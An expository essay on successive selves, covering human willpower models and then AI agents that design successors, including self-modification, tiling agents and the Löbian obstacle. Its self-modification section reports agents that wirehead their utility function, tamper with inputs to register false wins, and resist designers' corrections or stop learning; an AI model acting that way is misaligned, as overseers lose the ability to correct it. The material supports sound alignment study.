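The result fails without full memory, as it did for the forgetful agent who went left twice when going right twice would have been better. It can also fail for goals that are not discounted sums. Suppose each self in an endless line wants only that no self ever takes a drink. If every self expects its successors to drink, none can achieve the goal by abstaining, so none has a reason to abstain. Drinking by every self is therefore stable after every history, even though they would all get what they want if they all abstained. If the line had an end, the last self would abstain if all the others had, and the earlier selves could rely on that.

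### Identity in place of prediction

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* concedes that its example fails subgame perfection, but questions that criterion. People sometimes carry out punishments that no longer serve them, for example out of vengefulness, and an agent might distrust her later selves so deeply that she really would punish herself forever. The post therefore proposes that the threats an agent can credibly make depend on her *identity*, her model of what kind of agent she is.

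"Successor agents" conjectures that, for some classes of locally rational agents, all the selves can be seen as respecting a shared identity. Each self could then trust the others to respect it too, without having to predict them by assuming that all of them are rational, that all of them know this, and so on without end. On this view, a recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because she has come to see herself as sober, not because she has worked out how drinking it would change her forecasts of her own behaviour. Her identity works like a Schelling fence, a conspicuous line that people can agree not to cross, and respecting it probably takes less computation than modelling all the other selves.

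Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it still lacks a precise definition of identity. The simplest version of identity in the post is an intention to play a repeating sequence of acts. Playing 1 forever is a repeating sequence, so the distrustful agent also has an identity in this sense. A shared identity might explain why successive selves keep to the same pattern, but it can keep them in a bad pattern as easily as a good one.

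### Present bias makes the threat real

The proof of the one-shot deviation principle assumes that today's self and tomorrow's self value the rest of the future in the same way. Present bias violates this assumption. Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* gives the example of Jo, a student who can study or rest on each of the two days before an exam. Each day of study has a disutility of 3 and adds 5 to the value of her result. Each of her selves gives its own day twice the weight of the others (β = 1/2). The table shows the value of each outcome to Jo's selves on days one, two and three, in that order.

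| | Studies on day two | Rests on day two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies on day one | 1, 1, 14 | −1, 2, 7 |
| Rests on day one | 2, −1, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |

The self who has to study counts the burden of a day's study as 6 and the benefit as 5, so both selves rest, whatever the other does. No self would change its act on its own, whatever had happened before. Yet all three selves would prefer two days of study to two days of rest. If they gave every day equal weight, each would compare a burden of 3 with a benefit of 5 and study.

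Present bias can also make a threat credible. Suppose Jo faces a choice like this every day without end, again with β at 1/2. Studying lowers today's utility by 3 and brings later benefits worth 5 before β is applied, so today's self values it at 2.5 − 3, or −0.5, and would rather rest. Now suppose the selves follow a rule: each studies if every earlier self has studied and rests otherwise, so a single lapse ends the studying forever. Each later day of study is worth 5 − 3 = 2, which present bias reduces to 1. Keeping the rule is therefore worth −0.5 + δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + …, which is at least 0 if δ is at least 1/3. After a lapse, each self prefers to rest because it expects its successors to rest whatever it does.

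Jo's selves need a threat and can make a credible one, unlike the selves who wanted the same thing, who could not credibly threaten to play 0 forever and did not need to. But the rule has a weakness, which Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, give as a reason for not relying on repeated games of this kind. After a lapse, all the selves would be better off if they forgave it and started the rule again, and if today's self expects forgiveness, it has nothing to fear from a lapse. They also object that such games have infinitely many equilibria, so the theory doesn't predict which rule a person will follow, or whether she will follow one.

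### Ainslie's bargain between selves

George Ainslie has developed the best-known account of willpower as a bargain between a person's successive selves. In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (2007), he compares these selves to countries that dispute some things but share an interest in avoiding nuclear war. The selves, like the countries, need a clear criterion for what counts as breaking the truce.

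His account begins with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value is roughly inversely proportional to its delay, so it falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a reward's present value is its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. A reward of 30 today beats a reward of 100 in three days, since 100/4 is only 25. If the same choice will come up five times, ten days apart, and the person has to make one choice for all five, the small rewards are worth about 36 in total and the large ones about 42, so the person picks the large ones. Under exponential discounting, adding more pairs would leave the ratio of the two totals unchanged.

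Experiments support this part of the theory. Kris Kirby and Barbara Guastello found that students were more likely to wait for larger sums of money when they chose for five weeks at once than when they chose week by week. The effect was greater with pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats that chose for three trials at a time.

A dieter has to choose one dessert at a time, however, so something else has to tie the choices together. Ainslie proposes self-prediction. A person who gives in today can expect to give in on similar occasions, so she treats today's choice as a test case, with the whole series at stake. Her later selves respond to a lapse by expecting less of each other and acting on that expectation, not by taking revenge.

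Ainslie illustrates this with a game for a lecture audience. Members take turns saying either "cooperate", which earns a dime for everyone in the room, or "defect", which earns a dollar for the speaker alone. He stops the game at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. Cooperating costs the speaker 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads to more than nine extra acts of cooperation later on. If most people before her have defected, she can't expect that. If most have cooperated, her defection might end a run that would have earned her more than a dollar. When Ainslie tried the game on real audiences, people's feelings about each other affected the results too much for the game to be a clean test.

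The evidence for self-prediction is weaker than the evidence for bundling. Bénabou and Tirole describe another part of Kirby and Guastello's work, with people who had preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days. The experimenters told them that they would face the same choice again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days and could choose freely each time. A third of them switched to the larger sum. When the experimenters also suggested that today's choice was the best indication of later ones, 46% switched, but the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. When a single choice settled all five occasions, 84% switched. Ainslie himself calls the evidence on self-prediction "suggestive, but hardly proof". He also reports that people trying to break a habit are almost as likely to deny as to agree that a lapse today would make tomorrow harder.

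Ainslie gives more weight to a thought experiment by Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does today. Lecture audiences agree that she then has no reason to refuse a cigarette now. They say the same if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Ainslie concludes that today's cigarette matters as a precedent. But smoking today might also make tomorrow's craving stronger, and in both cases the angel's assurance removes that reason for refusing as well. The thought experiment shows that people refuse for the sake of later choices, but it doesn't show that self-prediction connects today's choice to later ones.

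People can also distrust their past selves. *On Defecting On Yourself*, a forum post that draws on Ainslie, gives the example of someone with a crippling fear of poison. Testing a meal takes a little trouble and brings relief. The person would most like to test just this once and then stop, but someone who tests today should expect to test tomorrow, so the only stable patterns are always testing and never testing. The post applies the same reasoning to rechecking one's own past work as if a stranger had done it.

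### A lapse as evidence about oneself

Bénabou and Tirole explain why a single lapse would affect later choices. In their model, people don't know how strong their will is. They find out when a craving comes, but afterwards they cannot recall how the craving felt, so they have to judge their willpower by what they did.

The model covers two days, each with a morning and an afternoon. In the morning, a person can indulge at once or try to abstain. Someone who tries will face a craving in the afternoon, and either holds out or gives up. The following numbers fit the assumptions:

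- Indulging is worth 4, but in the morning the temptation makes it feel like 8.
- Trying and then giving up is worth 6.
- Holding out brings 15, minus 5 for the craving, which leaves 10.

By the afternoon, holding out is worth 9 more than giving up, ignoring the craving. The craving reduces the value of holding out by 5 for a strong-willed person, who holds out, and by 10 for a weak-willed person, who gives up unless something else is at stake.

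On the second morning, a person who believes they have a probability *q* of being strong-willed compares 10*q* + 6(1 − *q*) with 8, and tries only if *q* is at least one half. Anyone who remembers giving up on the first day knows they are weak-willed, so they don't try again and end up with 4, when even a failed attempt would have given them 6.

That loss of 2 gives a weak-willed person a reason to hold out on the first afternoon. If the person is certain to remember a lapse and weighs the second day as much as the first, they hold out because 9 + 2 is more than the craving of 10. Weak-willed and strong-willed people then act alike, so the first day reveals nothing about which type a person is, and those who began with *q* at one half or more stay confident enough to try again. People who begin with less confidence give in some of the time or never try.

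This account avoids the problem of credible threats. The second day's self stops trying because it has evidence that an attempt would fail, not because it wants to punish the first, and forgiveness would not remove that evidence. The model also works with only two days, while Jo's rule needed an endless series. Its main weakness is that, as Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge, no study had directly tested whether people keep rules to protect their reputation with themselves.

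One implication is that strict parents can weaken a child's later self-control. A child who has no choice but to hold out learns nothing about their own will. If they began with little confidence in it, they will still have little when the parents are gone.

People can also become too strict with themselves. Suppose holding out is harder on some days than on others, and giving up is sometimes sensible. A person who later remembers giving up may be unable to tell whether they had a good excuse. To avoid looking weak to themselves, they may hold out even when it isn't worth it. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this contributes to workaholism, miserliness and anorexia, and they predict it most often in people with little self-confidence whose excuses are hard to verify. As a sign that people recognise the danger, they cite an experiment by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson in which about a quarter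 of the participants preferred a luxury prize, such as a massage, to cash worth at least as much. These participants explained that they would have spent the cash on things like rent.

Reputation also plays a part in a model by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), whose paper *Do Expected Utility Maximizers Have Commitment Issues?* was accepted by *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes the model as having a "day" self that makes commitments and a "night" self that has an incentive to honour them, because doing so builds a reputation for the following days. The post notes that the model treats the day self and the night self as the same two players every day. The night self therefore benefits later from the reputation it builds. If it acted only once, it would honour the commitment only if it cared enough about what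 happened to the selves after it.

### The person as a team

In all these accounts, each self asks what it should do, given what the others will do. A commenter on *On Defecting On Yourself* rejects this and prefers to think of himself as one entity extended in time, with tomorrow's self as much a part of him as his right hand. Gold's rival account allows both ways of thinking. A self can ask "What should I do now?", or it can identify with the whole person and ask "What should I, the person over time, do?" In the second case, it works out the best plan for the person and carries out its own part. Gold calls this *team reasoning*, a theory Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed to explain cooperation within groups.

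Gold's main example changes Jo's exam so that she passes only if she studies on both days. Passing is worth 10. In total over the three days, two days of study are worth 4 to the person, one day is worth −3, and none is worth 0. If a self that reasons for the team on day one expects the next self to do the same with probability *p*, studying is worth 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is more than 0 when *p* is above 3/7. Team reasoning therefore recommends a sacrifice only when later selves are likely enough to do their part. Gold thinks many temptations have this structure, because people want a result they can notice, such as fitting into a dress, and a single dessert makes no noticeable difference.

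The calculation assumes that a second self who does not identify with the person cares only about its own day. If it instead has the milder bias from the first version of the example, it will study without team reasoning once the first self has studied, because it compares a doubled burden of 6 with a gain of 10. The first self can foresee this and will study too. Gold also argues that equal concern for all of one's selves is not enough in a threshold case, because each self might still expect the others to rest. But if every self has that concern and can see what the earlier ones did, the one-shot deviation principle rules out this failure. Team reasoning is most useful where a self would otherwise give its successors very little weight, or where selves cannot observe one another's acts.

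The theory also gives plans a role that sophisticated choice does not. *Guard against temptation* (Gold 2021) describes an intention as a plan that one self works out for the whole person and stores in memory. A later self that identifies with the person can simply carry out its part, which answers the complaint that the theory demands too much reasoning of every self. Remembering the plan may also remind the later self that it belongs to a longer life, and so prompt it to identify with the person, which resolute choice does not require.

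Johanna Thoma poses a dilemma for theories that divide a person into selves. If the selves belong to one agent, that agent's latest preferences should replace the earlier ones. If they are separate agents, today's self never agreed to any scheme of cooperation. Gold replies by comparing the selves to successive governments. Each self takes a turn in power and can repeal what earlier selves decided, but it is supposed to govern for all of them. This explains how a self could be separate from the others and still belong to the same person, but it does not oblige a self in power to govern well.

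Psychological studies offer some indirect support. Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips found that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more willing to wait for rewards, and Bartels and Oleg Urminsky found that weakening that sense of connection makes people less patient. But people might wait because they give more weight to later selves, without reasoning as a team. A one-time temptation that the person will not remember would be a sharper test. On Ainslie's account and on Bénabou and Tirole's, the person has no reason to resist it, since no later self could learn anything from the choice. A self that identified with the whole person would still resist if giving in did more harm than good over her life.

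The hardest question for Gold is why a self should identify with the person at all. Instrumental rationality is choosing good means to one's ends, and in Gold's theory a self's ends depend on which agent it identifies with. A self that identifies only with the present is therefore rational to give in to temptation. The greater benefits of identifying with the person don't settle the question, because identifying with a larger group might bring greater benefits still. Gold suggests two ways to go beyond instrumental rationality. Christine Korsgaard argues that people need to see themselves as lasting agents to pursue projects that take time, though some projects might equally lead people to identify with a group. Michael Bratman appeals to a person's wish to govern her own life over time. He thinks there are good reasons to have this wish, though rationality does not require it.

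## Designing a successor and trusting its reasoning

A program with access to its own code can write out how its successor will reason. A person can't do this for tomorrow's self, although she can hope that self will care about her whole life. The program then has to decide which decision rule its successor should follow, and whether it has good reason to trust the successor's conclusions.

### What a causal agent would write

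Suppose a causal agent can rewrite its code at 7:00 and will face Newcomb's problem at 9:00, where the closed box may hold a million dollars and the open one holds a thousand. The predictor scans the agent to make its forecast. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains why the agent's choice of successor depends on when the scan happens.

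If the scan happens at 8:00, the code written at 7:00 will affect the forecast. A successor that takes one box will find a million dollars in it, while a successor that takes both will get only a thousand. The causal agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box, even though it would take both if it reached 9:00 with its old code.

If the scan happened at 6:00, nothing the agent writes at 7:00 can change the forecast. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is in the closed box. A successor that takes only that box can expect *q* × $1,000,000, and a successor that takes both can expect $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. So the agent writes a successor that takes both. The predictor can work this out from the 6:00 scan, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the successor gets $1,000.

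The predictor is equally well informed in both cases. The agent treats them differently because, when it compares possible successors, it holds fixed everything that its choice of code cannot cause.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A causal agent can rewrite itself at time 1. At time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy can rewrite itself, and at time 4 the copies play each other.

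At time 1, the agent sees that both players will run whatever code it writes, so it makes itself cooperate and gets 2 instead of 1. If it doesn't do this then, it won't do it at time 3 either, because each copy will regard the other's choice as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so neither copy rewrites itself and both end up with 1.

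This agent's values stay the same throughout, unlike those of Strotz's spendthrift, who changes plans because he gives pleasures more weight as they get closer. But by time 3 the agent can no longer affect the other player's code, so its earlier and later selves can pay to thwart each other. In Arbital's example, before the predictor arrives, a causal agent pays $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the open box behind. Once the predictor has gone, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away.

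### A rule with a cut-off

Arbital summarises the successor's rule as logical decision theory for correlations that formed after 7:00 and causal decision theory for those that formed earlier. *Logical decision theory* is a family of theories on which an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs or someone predicts it. Arbital's entry *Son of CDT*, named after the successor's usual nickname, adds that any agents the successor builds will keep the 7:00 cut-off rather than start a new one when they are created.

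The calculation for the 6:00 scan gives the causal agent a motive for the exception, because the agent expects the exception to bring in $1,000. It would have no such motive if creating a new successor made the predictor scan again. Some participants in online discussions have nonetheless argued that a causal agent would write a successor that follows logical decision theory everywhere, since such successors tend to end up richer.

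The best successor also depends on the situations the agent expects to face. If someone pays a fortune to agents that always choose the first option in alphabetical order, a causal agent will write a successor that chooses this way. Arbital's summary therefore applies only where payoffs depend on what the successor would do and not on how it reaches its decisions.

The clock time is also only a rough guide. Suppose that at 8:00 a stranger independently writes a program identical to the successor. The two programs will choose alike, but the successor will treat their choices as independent because the agent's rewrite at 7:00 did not affect the stranger's program. More exactly, Soares and Fallenstein say the successor always does what would have been best according to a causal evaluation made at the time of the rewrite.

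This lets anyone who knew the original code exploit the successor. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. The program knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

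The program would benefit from rewriting itself to refuse payment, because the researcher could foresee the rewrite from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal program treats any forecast based on its old code as beyond its influence. If the virus is coming anyway, refusing to pay raises the loss from $100 million to $150 million. Depending on what it believes about the forecast, the program might even pay up to $49 million to prevent anyone from making it refuse. A causal agent therefore cannot fix this weakness by rewriting itself, and Soares and Fallenstein think evidential agents are unstable for similar reasons. They favour an updateless theory that also accounts for logical connections between programs, but they had no complete formal version of it.

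Defenders of causal decision theory can accept that a causal agent would write a successor that takes one box. The philosopher James Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one and is rich. Rachel can wish she were like Irene, because the predictor offers such people more money, and still think that anyone facing the boxes should take both. This resembles Verbeek's conclusion about the toxin puzzle, that a disposition can benefit someone without being rational.

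Arbital objects that Joyce's view requires one theory for making choices and another for deciding what successor to create, while logical decision theory uses one for both. But a theory can recommend itself without being a good one. Arbital concedes that a rule of always picking the alphabetically first option would also pick itself, since "alphabetical decision theory" comes before "causal decision theory".

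### Whether the successor keeps the same goals

So far, the agent has changed its decision rule but kept its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will generally protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later selves pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether an agent does so depends on how it evaluates its future.

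In their model, each time the agent acts, it does something in the world and also selects the policy or utility function that its successor will use. Each period yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these utilities.

Their example is a program that earns rewards by playing chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program now earns an average reward of 0.5 per period, but would earn only 0.1 after the change because its successors would have no reason to play well. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant stream of rewards is worth ten times the reward per period. The table compares three ways of evaluating the change.

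| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy expected to choose future acts | Value of leaving the code alone | Value of changing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | the successor's | either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the current one | the current one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | the current one | the successor's | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it wants its successors to be satisfied by their own standards. Everitt and colleagues prove that adopting the constant function is always optimal for such an agent, because that function gives every future the maximum score. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score.

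The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes it will keep choosing moves as it does now. It therefore sees no difference between the two options and might accidentally destroy its ability to play chess. The realistic agent still cares about winning and foresees that a successor with the constant function would play badly, so it leaves the function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy the agent later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. No optimal policy therefore makes a harmful change, even when several policies tie for optimal, whereas an earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy does not modify itself.

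The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. An agent that is wrong about this could damage its goals while trying to serve them. The proof also assumes "modification independence", which means that modifications affect utility and the agent's predictions about the world only through the acts they lead to. Newcomb's problem with an 8:00 scan violates this, because the contents of the box depend on the code the agent wrote at 7:00. A causal agent can therefore have a reason to replace its decision rule in that problem even if it evaluates the future realistically.

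The theorem also does not prevent the chess program from tampering with the game to make it register wins that never happened. This would change the information going into the utility function but not the function itself.

Keeping the original goal can be a problem. If the designers specified it badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the goal to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar acts usually lowers expected utility by its current estimate.

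### Trust without prediction

A successor with the right goal can still reason badly. An agent could check its successor by predicting everything it will do and confirming that each act is good only if the agent already knew whatever it hoped the successor would work out. Similarly, someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) therefore proposed the *Vingean principle*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an account of how an agent can trust its successor should allow for the agent being unable to predict what the successor will do. The agent has to rely on general facts, such as the successor's goal and standards of evidence. *Vingean reflection* is this kind of reasoning about one's successors. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute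 (MIRI), introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how to make an initial agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only on proof. It reasons in a formal theory T, which consists of axioms and rules of inference and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Before doing anything, it must prove in T that the act is safe, meaning that the act will either achieve the goal or change nothing important. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It would like to argue as follows:

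1. The successor will perform an act only if T contains a proof that the act is safe.
2. If T contains a proof that an act is safe, then the act is safe.
3. So every act that the successor performs will be safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by inspecting the successor's code. Line 2 is harder to establish, even though the agent already relies on proofs in T whenever it acts, because the agent has to prove line 2 inside T. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that T can prove "if T proves *S*, then *S*" only if T can prove *S* itself. The agent can therefore establish line 2 only for acts that T already proves safe, and not as a general claim about whatever the successor might do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

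### Why T cannot vouch for itself

Let *S* be the sentence "opening the valve is safe", and write □*S* for "T contains a proof of *S*". The argument for Löb's theorem uses a few facts about T. If T proves a sentence *X*, then T also proves □*X*, and T proves □*X* → □□*X*. T also proves that its proofs can be chained, so that if □(*X* → *Y*) and □*X*, then □*Y*. Now assume that T proves □*S* → *S*.

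1. Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves. Let *L* be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if □*L*, then *S*".
2. Suppose T contains a proof of *L*. It then contains a proof that □*L* implies *S*, and also a proof of □*L*. Chaining these gives a proof of *S*. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves □*L* → □*S*.
3. By assumption, T proves □*S* → *S*. So T proves □*L* → *S*.
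4. But that is equivalent to *L*, so T proves *L*.
5. Since T proves *L*, it also proves □*L*.
6. From lines 3 and 5, T proves *S*.

This holds whatever *S* is about. If T could prove line 2 of the agent's argument for every possible act, it would prove every act safe, including disastrous ones. An agent that added line 2 to its axioms would therefore lose its safeguard.

One way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Suppose we strengthen T by adding the axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses the stronger theory can trust a successor that uses plain T. But each successor can then prove less than the agent that built it. The chain must also end, because however many times we strengthen T this way, only finitely many steps lead back down.

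Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline. One uses an endless series of theories, each of which accepts proofs in the next as long as a certain condition holds. The condition is true at every step, but the theories cannot prove that it always will be. This stops them from proving their own reliability, which would make them inconsistent. But in one version, an agent that uses these theories reaches the strange conclusion that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

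Their other method adds an unknown number *k* to the theory. As long as *k* is above zero, the agent can accept its successor's proofs, but the guarantee it gets covers one step fewer. From outside the theory, we can let *k* be as large as we like, but the agent can never prove that *k* is above zero, and it is unclear what the number would mean to the agent.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports another partial success. Certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can first prove some basic facts about their environment, and Soares shows that causal graphs with a particular structure meet this requirement.

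### Trust by expected utility

Most agents in decision theory rely on probabilities rather than proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give the first results of this kind for updateless agents, in what they call mathematical sketches.

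By their definition, one self trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Whether it trusts the other depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties tiles if earlier selves that have it trust later selves that have it. The selves need not belong to one agent. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of the research project, presents tiling as part of the question of when one intelligence can trust another. Demski and colleagues apply the idea to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and to an AI system that is content to let people correct it.

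The simplest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, before learning anything. The argument assumes only *policy fairness*, that is, that policies with the same outward behaviour are equally good. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without one. The agent could, for example, plan from the start to do what the modification would have made it do. The two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This conclusion can fail without fairness, for example if someone pays agents to rewrite their code.

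Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every act, so no self ever has to trust another. Powerful agents also could not work that way, because they have to do some new thinking in new situations.

They therefore turn to an updateless agent that chooses one act at a time. In each situation, it picks the act with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs, without yet knowing what it would do in other situations. A version of the forgetful agent's left-right game shows that this agent can have a good reason to modify itself. The agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and presses again, knowing this is its second press. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mismatch pays nothing.

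As before, the selves can get stuck on the worse pair, here if each thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to press red. But if the first self could press green and also rewrite the code so that the second self presses green, it would strictly prefer to do so, because it would be sure of $10.

Demski and colleagues can rule out such cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent judges each act in that policy to be at least as good as its own act. Together with policy fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions instead.

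| Assumption | What it requires | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited self-modification | Each modification fixes one act in one other situation and cannot force further modifications. | One modification could set off a chain of others, which the proof does not cover. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later act is worth the same as that act's happening unforced, with the earlier act looking the same from outside. | Someone could reward the rewriting itself. |
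| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects "whichever later act belongs to the best pair" to do at least as well as the best pair of acts it can name. | The agent might lock in a particular act because it doubts its later calculation. |
| Action coordination | The later act that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair. | The agent could get stuck on the red button. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows its decision rule, though it may not know which acts the rule will select. | The agent might fix a later act in case its later self follows some other rule. |

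The proof compares a modification with the best the agent could do by leaving itself alone:

1. By fine-grained fairness, forcing a later act is worth the same as only pretending to rewrite the code and then performing that act anyway.
2. This cannot be worth more than the best available pair, made up of an ordinary act now and any act later.
3. By faith in joint argmax, that pair is worth no more than the best ordinary act now, combined with whichever later act belongs to the best pair.
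4. By action coordination, that later act is the one the agent's own rule would select.
5. The agent already knows that it will follow its rule, so this adds no new information. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary act.

This argument is partly consistent with the Vingean principle, because the agent never needs to predict which act its later self will choose. But it must either know how good that act will be or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it comes close to breaking the principle. Suppose the agent can name a later move worth 6, but thinks its later self is so likely to miscalculate that leaving the choice open is worth only 5. The agent would then rather force the move, even though its decision rule is not at fault.

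The limits on self-modification are also severe, and Demski and colleagues expect that other researchers can relax them but not remove them. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and the known ways of doing this without contradiction take more computation than any real agent could perform.

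They suggest starting again from *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities improve as the agent thinks for longer, but at the start they can be almost anything. This is a problem for an updateless agent, which judges its acts by its earliest beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on those beliefs would solve it, but have not proved this.

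### Relaxing perfect knowledge

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a self-published manuscript without a byline, online by June 2026, tries to remove the need for such accurate self-knowledge. It first allows the agent to overestimate the value of the best pair of acts by some amount ε, relative to what its later choice will deliver. This error does not grow in the proof, so the agent will never prefer a modification by more than ε.

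The manuscript then considers an agent that makes the same kinds of decision over many rounds and learns from the rewards. If the agent's estimates come to match the rewards it receives, and its beliefs about its own choices come to match how often it makes them, its average error falls towards zero. Under some further conditions, its average preference for modifying itself also falls towards zero.

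An agent's average error would still approach zero if it badly overvalued some modification in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If the modification were permanent, the error in round 10 would be enough to do the damage. This result therefore gives less protection than the theorem of Demski and colleagues, which applies to every decision.

One of the further conditions is that the agent can infer nothing from what it does in one situation about what it would do in the other. A numerical example in the manuscript shows why this matters. Depending on what the agent does in the other situation, act A yields 0.9 or 0.2 and act B yields 0.8 or 0.1, so A is better by 0.1 in either case. But if choosing A is a sign that the agent will make the worse choice in the other situation, and choosing B is a sign that it will make the better one, A looks worth 0.2 and B looks worth 0.8.

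Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with taking both boxes corresponding to A. A condition that rules out such connections is hard for selves of one agent to meet, because they all use the same decision rule and so are especially likely to choose alike.

The manuscript proposes two ways to do without this condition. In the first, the agent checks that its actual choice is the best partner for every act it might take in the other situation. This supports trust only where the check succeeds, and the agent may miss a better policy elsewhere. In the second, the agent is required to keep exploring, so that it learns the value of each combination by trying it. Everitt and colleagues' warning applies here, because exploring usually lowers expected utility as the agent currently estimates it. Unless the agent values what it will learn highly enough, a later self will have a reason to delete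 the requirement.

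## Choosing which thoughts to hold

Few agents can rewrite their own decision rules, but every agent that thinks changes the state it will act from next. Someone who spends an evening rehearsing an argument with a colleague will arrive at work in a different mood, with different replies ready. Thinking is therefore a mild way of designing a successor, and an agent can ask which thoughts would serve it well.

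### A thought as a move

*Holding a thought* means keeping something in mind so that it is available to the next self and can influence it. In a model of successive selves, this is a move like any other. Let *m* stand for the agent's mental state, which covers its beliefs, wants and plans and whatever it is paying attention to. Holding a thought *t* turns *m* into some later state *m*′, and the next self chooses an act from there. The thought is worth whatever the present self expects to get from that act:

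```
V(t) = sum over m′ of  P(m′ | m, t) × U(act the next self chooses in m′)
```

For the woman with the alarm clock, leaving the clock by the bed is worth 2 + 8*p*, where *p* is her chance of getting up. If *p* is 0.5, that is worth 6, so she does better to put the clock across the room, which is worth 8. Suppose that picturing the alarm going off and her feet landing on the floor would raise *p* to 0.8. Leaving the clock by the bed would then be worth 8.4. The thought is worth 0.4 to her, since she could get 8 without it. If she had nowhere else to put the clock, the thought would be worth 2.4. A thought that never changes what anyone does is worth nothing in this model, which leaves out the effort of thinking and any value thoughts have in themselves.

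In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky describes a similar way of getting out of bed. He imagines himself getting up in a few moments, puts that image where his mind keeps its pending plans, and lets it turn into movement. He regards the image as a plan he is editing, even though it feels like a prediction. He insists on the difference because he thinks people should decide what is true without considering the consequences of believing it.

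He copes with his expectation that AI will end the world in the same way, by refusing to hold any script in which he goes mad in response. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that a breakdown would be only natural are likely to make it their default reaction. He doubts that many others can copy him. One commenter replied that ruling out bad scripts is not enough, because staying sane in an unprecedented situation also requires knowing what to do. Another objected to his contempt for journalists who ask how he is coping, since dismissing people in advance prevents him from learning anything from them.

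A self can also prepare a thought for a later self to use. *Don’t Believe You’ll Self-Deceive* recommends repeating to oneself that double-thinking never works, so that "I can't fool myself!" comes to mind whenever the temptation arises. *Do I contradict myself?* suggests that one can build habits by setting up the right Newcomb-like problems for oneself. The alarm example has this structure if tonight's self leaves the clock by the bed only when she predicts that she will get up. Tonight's self is then the predictor, and her six o'clock self benefits from being reliable.

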